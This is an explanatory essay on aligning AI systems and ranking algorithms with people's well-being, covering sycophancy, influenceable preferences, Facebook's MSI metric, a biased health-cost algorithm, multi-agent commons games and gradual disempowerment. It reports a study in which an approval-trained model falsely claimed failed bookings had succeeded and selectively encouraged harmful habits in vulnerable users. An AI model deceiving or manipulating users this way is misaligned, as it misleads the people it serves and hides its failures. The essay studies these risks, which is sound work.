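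The trial is still a warning about training on ratings. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. A company that collected ratings after each conversation would record that preference but miss any later loss in people's satisfaction with their friends, and the friends could not rate the conversation.

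### Preferences that the system itself changes

Ratings and choices also depend on when people make them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food, and the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

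The choice is harder if the assistant can influence Alice. Suppose it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well. If it were trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it would soothe her. She would end up happy with a diet that would have horrified her at the start, and she would sincerely give the assistant a high rating.

Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function change in response to the AI's actions. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them, so showing him one scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. If the system makes ten choices, and leaving Bob alone scores zero, the totals depend on whose preferences count:

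| Preferences that count | Conspiracy theories every time | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Scoring a system by Bob's preferences at each moment rewards it for changing him, because the gains from satisfying his new preferences soon exceed the single loss under his old ones. Systems that maximise a user's total clicks are scored in roughly this way. Using only his preferences at the end is worse, because the system can shape the preferences that determine its score.

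Following Bob's starting preferences protects him in this example, but the same approach can keep other people in harmful beliefs. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the values of a user, Charlie, and then keeps following them. If Charlie starts out attached to unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them even when he would otherwise have begun to question them. If Bob had started out believing in conspiracy theories, a system that followed his starting preferences would have kept giving him more of them.

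A formula can't always separate good influence from bad. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The scores could be exactly the same as for a bad influence, yet most people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point about their model, which can describe how an influence changes somebody's preferences but can't always show whether the change is legitimate.

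*Reflective* preferences, meaning what Bob would want after thinking carefully with good information, seem to handle both cases. He would probably be glad of the piano lessons and sorry about the conspiracy theories. But the system can only guess at his reflective preferences, as with the village woman's informed desires. And if it supplies the information Bob reflects on, it can influence his conclusion. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling changing preferences and found that each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

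Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a practical distinction between guidance that a person has agreed to and goals that someone else imposes on her. Alice agreed to guidance when she made her first request. She could also decide in advance how to cancel it, for instance by having the assistant wait a day before ordering fast food. The wait would leave the decision to her, though it wouldn't settle which of her requests was right.

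*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval can produce manipulation. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on positive and negative ratings from other language models simulating users. In one task, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

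In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of them rewarded it for agreeing, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habit, while giving the others suitable advice. This would be hard to see in an average over all users. The manipulative models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

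Vulnerable people may be harder to identify among real users than in the experiment, where the researchers had written hints about each simulated user's gullibility into that user's background. The experiment shows that training a model on approval can teach it to manipulate a few people, but not how often commercial training does so.

### Principles in writing

If ratings reward the wrong thing, a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow. A model can then judge possible answers against those principles, and the company can use the judgements for training. An Anthropic experiment did this with the single principle of doing what is best for humanity. Written principles make the aims public, but the model still has to interpret words like "well-being", and it usually learns from other signals at the same time.

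In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging compulsive use. Claude may let people depend on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it but also care about whether the person has other people to turn to. Anthropic thus asks Claude to follow people's reflective preferences, and relies on it to judge what they are.

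To protect society as a whole, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to third parties, refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and preserve people's ability to reason for themselves. Claude's constitution contains no formula for collective well-being and no rule for how much one person's loss should count against another's gain.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the late 2025 versions, OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users and to support their relationships with other people. It rules out using the models for mass manipulation or to undermine people's participation in civic life. But it doesn't want them to adopt goals beyond those in their instructions, and it tells them not to act as enforcers of morality. A model that followed the Model Spec would refuse to help deceive voters, but it would not try to improve society on its own initiative. This limit protects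 people from a model with a mistaken idea of what is good for society, but it also means that someone would have to ask the model about the woman who lost her bus.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but there is evidence that the models fall short. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay one. To get a neutral chatbot for their trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove validating language from GPT-4o's answers in a second pass, because language models tend to agree with users by default.

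Cheng and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, but they reported their results in 2025, so those results can't show whether Anthropic's 2026 constitution works. A good test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the principle, and follow their users for months.

### Asking a group

Employees of the two companies wrote most of these principles, although the models affect many other people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers combined the statements that had broad support into a constitution. It overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic was using, and Anthropic trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution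 did about as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on a standard benchmark.

Keeping only the statements that most people agreed on removed some of the hardest questions. Participants were divided over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the organisers left out that statement and a rival one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Most participants could accept the resulting rules, but the rules did not settle which should come first, a question that matters a great deal for collective well-being.

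The *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is designed to find common ground on such questions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top-ranked statement. The members then criticise it, and the system produces a revised statement.

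In experiments in Britain with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers repeated the process with a demographically representative sample of 200 people. These results are encouraging for finding words that people can agree on, but the system chooses statements by predicted approval, as RLHF does. It doesn't check facts, so a group could unite behind a policy that harms its members.

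In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person to find the value behind their answer, such as helping someone think for herself. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a *moral graph*, in which arrows point from each value to the ones participants considered wiser.

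A moral graph preserves more information than a vote because it records which values people consider wiser in which situations. Women who had sought advice about abortion contributed some of the highest-ranked values, although their answers got no extra weight. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share considered the graph fair even if their own value didn't rank first. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, not whether a chatbot trained on the graph would give advice that improved people's lives.

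Each of these projects drew on people from a single country. None could ask future generations, and a survey of adults leaves out children. Even a perfect random sample can miss the people who have most to lose. If the city has a million residents and invites 1,000 of them at random, there is about a 95% chance that it will invite none of the fifty people who depend on the bus. The organisers could invite some of them deliberately, but only if somebody had already noticed that the street plan would affect them.

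## Algorithms that have been given social goals

Several organisations have given algorithms social goals, such as users' well-being, patients' health or a fair division of money. Each system's target was a number that stood in for something people cared about, though none of the systems ran a whole society.

### YouTube and the billion hours

In 2011, while YouTube was building the system that suggests what to watch next, senior engineer Cristos Goodrow urged his bosses to maximise the time people spent watching instead of the number of videos they opened. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) takes his reasoning from a book of interviews. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, and in 2016 its engineers found about 150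 small changes that increased watch time.

Google, which owns YouTube, later acknowledged that people can watch for longer without having a good experience. Around 2015, YouTube began asking viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations. By 2019, its engineers had described a system that predicted clicks, viewing time and satisfaction, such as whether a viewer would like a video.

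The best sign that this approach can work comes from YouTube's separate decision to stop recommending tabloid-style clickbait, such as "World's Worst Parents", a video whose preview picture showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown. Goodrow attributed this to people finding more satisfying videos, but he is an executive describing his own product, and there is no published comparison group. His account suggests that a company can give up some engagement without losing it for good, but Stray found no public evidence on whether viewers were better off.

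### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook named well-being as its aim. In December 2017 its researchers wrote that passive scrolling can make people feel worse, while exchanging messages and comments with friends can do them good. The next month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told his product teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He told investors that Facebook would measure such interactions by asking a panel of thousands of people what they had found meaningful. A related change to video recommendations cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

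Stray, relying only on public statements, saw this as evidence that a large company would accept less engagement for a social purpose. He also criticised Facebook for publishing nothing about the effect on well-being. In Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, he noted that users had answered surveys but had no say in choosing the metric.

In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents that revealed a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. The documents also showed how staff had built the metric in little more than a month. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz), staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of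 feedback they found meaningful. Staff also gave some posts extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how much more people would post, so the weights partly reflected what kept people posting.

At launch, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. A comment could qualify as significant if it had about five different words. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.3 for strangers, for example. A five-word insult therefore earned as much as a five-word condolence, and 30 times as much as a like from the same person. Before the adjustment for closeness, a post that provoked 20 significant angry comments scored 600 points, three times as much as a holiday photo with 200 likes.

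The change did some good. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and more people used Facebook each day. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that a post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while articles on self-care and animals did not spread well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from 50% to 80% negative. Publishers and parties wrote angrier posts because these now reached more readers, which is an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

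Facebook's staff proposed fixes, one of which was to stop boosting posts that the algorithm predicted would be reshared in long chains. Early tests on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to a manager's notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to improve people's well-being, but protecting MSI was now a reason to reject a change that might have improved well-being. Later that year, Facebook cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero.

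The documents are better evidence of how people responded to the formula than of how much harm it did. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, and political parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the change. Neither news report describes a controlled comparison of users' well-being with and without MSI.

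### What happens when researchers change the ranking

Measuring a ranking algorithm's effect is hard because people also choose whom to follow. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* linked hostile political posts to engagement, but its data were correlational and could not isolate the effect of the platforms' algorithms.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated the two. In February 2023 they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets.

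| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, but they said they would rather not see the political tweets it picked.

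Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had asked to see. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When they broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell without readers seeing more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

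Asking people what they would ideally like reveals more than their clicks do. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on ideal preferences with ones based on what people actually wanted. People were less likely to choose those based on ideal preferences and enjoyed them less. But they felt better off, felt their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that looked only at clicks would have dropped the version its customers later valued more.

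In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds. Ten days of seeing less hostility made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. According to Milli and colleagues, the change did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on feelings towards the other party over three months.

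Both experiments changed the feeds of some users while everyone else's stayed the same, so publishers and parties had no reason to write differently. MSI did damage mainly by changing what they wrote, and an experiment of this kind would miss that. It would also miss the benefit if a kinder ranking led politicians to write kinder posts. The same limit applies to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray (2023) planned as an open competition in *Orienting AI Toward Peace*. A panel would choose five ranking algorithms and test them on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension, which lets outsiders test a ranking on real feeds.

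### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software ranks patients by risk. One widely used product ranked them by predicted medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the product gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were equally ill.

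Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, so she gets too little care, and it costs $7,000. Software that ranks patients' needs by predicted cost will rank the first woman higher, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

Checking the software's accuracy would not have exposed the fault, because the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validation, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. More data about patients may not help either. If the data include the fact that a patient lives next to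 a hospital, the software may predict higher costs for her and move her up the list, though she is no sicker than anyone else. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this case to study how the choice of such risk factors affects which patients the software selects.

Obermeyer's team calculated from patient records that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The team then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, the manufacturer found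 the same pattern in its own national data.

Later researchers turned the lesson into routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has developers ask whether what they predict is a good proxy for what patients need. A 2025 study of a method called AEquity compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as targets, and could identify the least biased one using data on only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. These tools make the fault easier to find, but they don't show how many health systems have looked for it. The need is wide. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business".

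### A planner that learned to tax

In a simulation, an algorithm can try out thousands of tax systems, which no government would let it do on its citizens. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated economy in which four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with its coins and falls with the work it does. A *planner*, another learning system, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten simulated years. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

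The planner had one of two objectives. The first was a weighted average of the agents' utilities that counted poorer agents more heavily. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, though it is closer to what philosophers call prioritarian. The second was equality, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by productivity, which is total income. Under this objective, a tax that raised equality from 0.5 to 0.6 and cut productivity from 1,000 to 900 would be an improvement, because the score would rise from 500 to 540. The score leaves out effort, so two economies whose agents hold the same numbers of coins score the same even if the agents in one work twice as hard.

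The researchers compared the planner with a well-known formula for optimal income tax by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where that formula is known to be optimal, the planner arrived at nearly the same tax. In the trading economy it did better:

| Agents in the economy | Gain in weighted utility over the Saez tax | Gain in equality × productivity over the Saez tax |
|---|---|---|
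| 4 | More than 8% | More than 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

High-earning agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still achieved the highest welfare of any system tested, because it learned at the same time as the agents and could adapt to their tax avoidance. Facebook had no such simulation for its new ranking, and found out how publishers would respond only after billions of people were using it.

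In the four-agent economy, the planner taxed middle incomes at the highest rates and the brackets just above and below them at the lowest. Zheng and colleagues could give no intuitive explanation for schedules like this, which a finance minister would struggle to defend to voters. They also state that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

### A rule that people voted for

Zheng and colleagues chose the planner's definition of welfare themselves. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid that choice in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) by training a system to win votes. Four people played an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. They each decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

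The researchers compared their system with three familiar rules. *Strict egalitarian* divides the fund equally. *Libertarian* returns to each player 1.6 times what she put in. *Liberal egalitarian* pays each player according to the share of her own coins she contributed. If a player with 10 coins contributes 5, and three players with 2 coins each contribute everything, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

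| Rule | Paid to the richer player | Paid to each poorer player | Richer player's total | Her total if she had contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The libertarian rule gives the richer player a reason to contribute but leaves the others poor. Under either of the other two rules, she does better by keeping her coins, which leaves less for everybody.

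Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had behaved and voted, then trained their system to design a rule that would win these virtual players' votes. The rule it found is roughly liberal egalitarian, except that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of what they have. In a test, 2,508 new people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under one of the others, then voted on which to play again for money. The new rule won 66% of the votes against strict egalitarian, 61% against libertarian and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it did no better than liberal egalitarian.

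The researchers also spent about an hour training 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In a new group of 244 players, 62% preferred the system's rule to these referees' decisions.

The system did worse when the researchers trained it on simulated players who acted only to maximise their own return, rather than on imitations of real people. When incomes were unequal, this version paid mainly the three poorer players, who could form a majority. When real people played, the richer players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. The version trained on imitations of real people won 57% of the votes against it.

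These are good experiments, with real people and real money, but they can't show how such a rule would work in a society. The players were strangers who spent less than half an hour together, and they couldn't move abroad or lobby for different rules. The AI Economist simplifies even more. The researchers wrote each agent's utility function, so the planner didn't have to work out what was good for anyone, whereas a real planner would have only surveys and records to go on. Koster and colleagues also warn that a system trained to win majorities could sacrifice a minority, and they reject the idea of "AI government".

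Later work has kept to similar settings. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) discusses planners that use incentives or penalties to stop people from exhausting a shared resource such as a fishery. In another 2025 study, Koster and colleagues trained a system to hand out a resource that players could either keep or return with interest. The system learned to give out less when the resource ran low, and to temporarily give less to players who kept too much. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, and players preferred it.

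### Who chose the measure

Richer measures helped when they added information that the old measure lacked. Data on illness improved the health algorithm, and questions about ideals improved the recommendations. Facebook also began with a richer idea than clicks, but turned it into MSI, a count of comments and reshares that publishers and parties could easily push up. The health algorithm failed without patients gaming it, and Obermeyer's team could check its cost predictions against medical records. Facebook had surveys in which users reported worse feeds, but it continued to judge changes partly by their effect on MSI.

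In most of these cases, a company or a research team chose the measure. Even in the voting experiment, the researchers chose a majority vote as the test. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) argues that a metric can hide a political decision, and that the people affected should help to construct it, for instance by judging which of two posts should rank higher. Stray describes a similar approach at a food charity, where researchers modelled how each group involved, including the volunteer drivers, would weigh travel time against a neighbourhood's poverty. The models then vote on where each donation should go. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (2023) reports on community-led well-being measures at a university during the pandemic.

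Participation makes a measure more legitimate and can reveal what its designers have left out. However, it would not have been enough at Facebook. The 69,000 people in its survey could explain which comments mattered to them, but they couldn't have known how a political party in Poland would write its posts once comments were worth 30 points.

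## When each AI serves its own user

In each of those cases, one organisation chose a measure for everybody. A personal AI assistant takes instructions from its own user, who can correct its mistakes. All the users could end up worse off even if every assistant gave its user exactly what she wanted, although this arrangement seems to avoid the problem of defining well-being for a whole society.

### Ten assistants and one clinic

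Suppose ten patients share a clinic, and each has an AI assistant that books appointments. An assistant can reserve several slots, keep the most convenient one and cancel the rest at the last minute. This raises its own user's well-being by 3 points but lowers that of each of the other nine patients by 1 point, because they wait longer.

If all ten assistants reserve extra slots, each patient gains 3 and loses 9, ending at −6. If none of them does, everyone stays at 0. Yet reserving extra slots adds 3 to an assistant's own user's score whatever the other nine assistants do. If just one assistant holds back, its user ends at −9, while the others end at 3 − 8 = −5.

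Better understanding would not solve this. Each assistant could know exactly what the extra waiting does to the other patients and still reserve the slots, because its job is to serve its own user.

Economists call the longer waits an *externality*, an effect on people who have not agreed to it and are not compensated for it. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use this idea to distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation running it. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone the system affects. The booking assistants have direct alignment but not social alignment. Korinek and Balwit complain that many definitions of AI alignment refer to what "we" want without saying who "we" are.

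A socially aligned AI system can still harm some people. A company that uses AI to improve its product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies accept that. Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system respect the rankings a society generally agrees on, for instance that saving lives is better than not saving them. This doesn't require a complete social ranking, but it gives no guidance where people are divided.

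Testing the assistants one at a time would not reveal the problem at the clinic. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that many harms come from numerous AI systems acting together over time, while engineers tend to think about single products. It is then unclear who should prevent the harm.

### Norms, laws and prices

The patients might come to regard hoarding appointments as rude. Korinek and Balwit think economists underrate informal norms like this, and they note that AI developers' ethical views already affect what companies build. But norms work best in communities of people, and they affect a corporation only through its staff, customers and shareholders.

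The clinic could also ban extra reservations or charge for them. A fee of 9, equal to the other patients' total loss, would deter someone who gains 3. Someone with unpredictable night shifts, for whom the extra slots are worth 12, would still pay, and the patients as a group would be 3 points better off than under a ban. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans for activities like this, where some amount is worth having, and the revenue can go to the people harmed. The fee has to be about right, though. A fee of 4 would stop the original ten patients, but someone who gains 5 would still pay it, and the others would lose 9.

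Lawmakers have mostly placed such duties on the people and companies that operate AI. Korinek and Balwit argue that the systems themselves should have these duties too, because operators may ignore the law or fail to control what they have built. A rule that booking software may hold only one slot per patient would apply to all ten assistants, so no patient would be at a disadvantage for not holding extra slots. Software can also be easier to inspect than people. For example, a regulator can test a bank's lending algorithm for bias more easily than the separate judgements of its loan officers.

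New capabilities can make old rules inadequate. Korinek and Balwit observe that few countries needed laws against mass surveillance when it required a huge staff, but AI has made it cheap.

### Experiments with shared resources

Researchers have tested how language models behave in such situations, usually in simple games. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. This suggested that models with better reasoning would do better.

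Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. They used a *public goods game*, much like the investment game that Koster and colleagues ran with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. The common fund again grew by 60%, and the group's members divided it equally. If all seven contribute everything, each gets back 32 tokens. But each token a player contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to her, so she ends up with more if she keeps it. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The researchers did not tell the models what to aim for.

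| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | Close to none by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All the reasoning models tested contributed less on average than any of the ordinary ones, although o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini had only one run each. Llama contributed as much as people did, but it almost always used rewards, whereas people mostly punished those who held back. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, so a group of models that cooperates as much as people do may still react differently when somebody cheats.

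These models are now old, and the difference between the two kinds has since narrowed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including a public goods game. The newer models almost always chose the selfish action, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the newer models were following instructions, as a directly aligned AI would for a user who wanted only their own gain.

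Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, first in an even mix of models and then after a simulation in which users kept switching to the most successful ones.

| Arrangement | Even mix | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with a record of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
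| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

A mediator makes choices for the players who delegate to it, under a plan that everyone knows in advance. At the clinic, it could book one slot per patient if all ten assistants delegate, and otherwise book extra slots for those that did. If one assistant backed out to hoard, the mediator would then hoard for the other nine, and that assistant's user would end at −6 instead of 0. A contract could make any hoarder give 1 point to each of the other nine patients, which works like the fee of 9. In the experiment, the models themselves wrote the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

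Competition between models helped here because the arrangements rewarded cooperation. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested competition without such arrangements in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for users who asked for either selfish or public-spirited behaviour. The strategies played in anonymous groups with no communication, and simulated users copied whoever was earning more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare fell to a low level.

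One reason may be that in their public goods game, contributing one unit returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of 4, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. Something similar already happens outside games. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' web crawlers, which competed so aggressively for training data that they knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

Agents can also fail as a group when their interests don't conflict. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

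In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to survive. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them, and they had to obey any that passed. Rehm ran eight models five times each. With plenty of fish, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

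In the harshest version, the fishery eventually supplied only 28 fish a round, enough for four of the five agents. Lawmaking raised the survival rate only from 0% to 2.5%. A group could exile a member and still count as successful if nobody starved. Agents often proposed this but usually voted it down. Extended reasoning raised the rate to 27.5%, as did a starting reserve of 100 units. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed a member, while 10 of the 11 with the reserve kept all five.

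The way Rehm presented a law to the voters also strongly affected the result. The same exile law won 8% of votes when a preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the removal was put off until a future crisis. A society that let AI agents vote on its behalf could get very different laws depending on who designed the ballot.

### Gradual disempowerment

A clinic can change its booking rules because its managers still answer to patients and the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could erode this kind of accountability across a whole society, even if no AI ever tries to seize power and each system does what its operator asks. The argument runs as follows:

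1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's labour and cooperation.
2. AI could do most of this work better or more cheaply, and organisations that keep people in charge would lose out to rivals that don't.
3. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them.
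4. Losses in one area would speed up losses in others, as when companies use their AI profits to lobby against limits on automation.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over society, and perhaps even the means to survive.

A government that lives on taxes from its workers has reason to keep them healthy and educated, and its power is limited by what its soldiers are willing to do. If its revenue came from AI companies and machines did the soldiers' work, both that incentive and that limit would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live off income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' support.

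The comparison supports the claim that dependence matters, but it doesn't show that it is decisive. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Being needed is also not enough to protect people. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour, but the slaves had little power because they could not withhold it. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work but still receive pensions, partly because they vote. Legal rights can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people can defend those rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which almost nobody's labour is needed.

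The claim that AI will replace people in most roles is a forecast. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. If people instead remain essential to a large part of the economy, they will keep much of their bargaining power.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' argument treats technology as the driving force and leaves out conflict and organised resistance. He thinks it includes only feedback that worsens people's loss of influence, although people also respond to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can start a run on it, and fear of losing influence to AI could likewise start political movements long before the loss is complete. He expects major conflict, possibly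 with reversals, rather than a steady decline.

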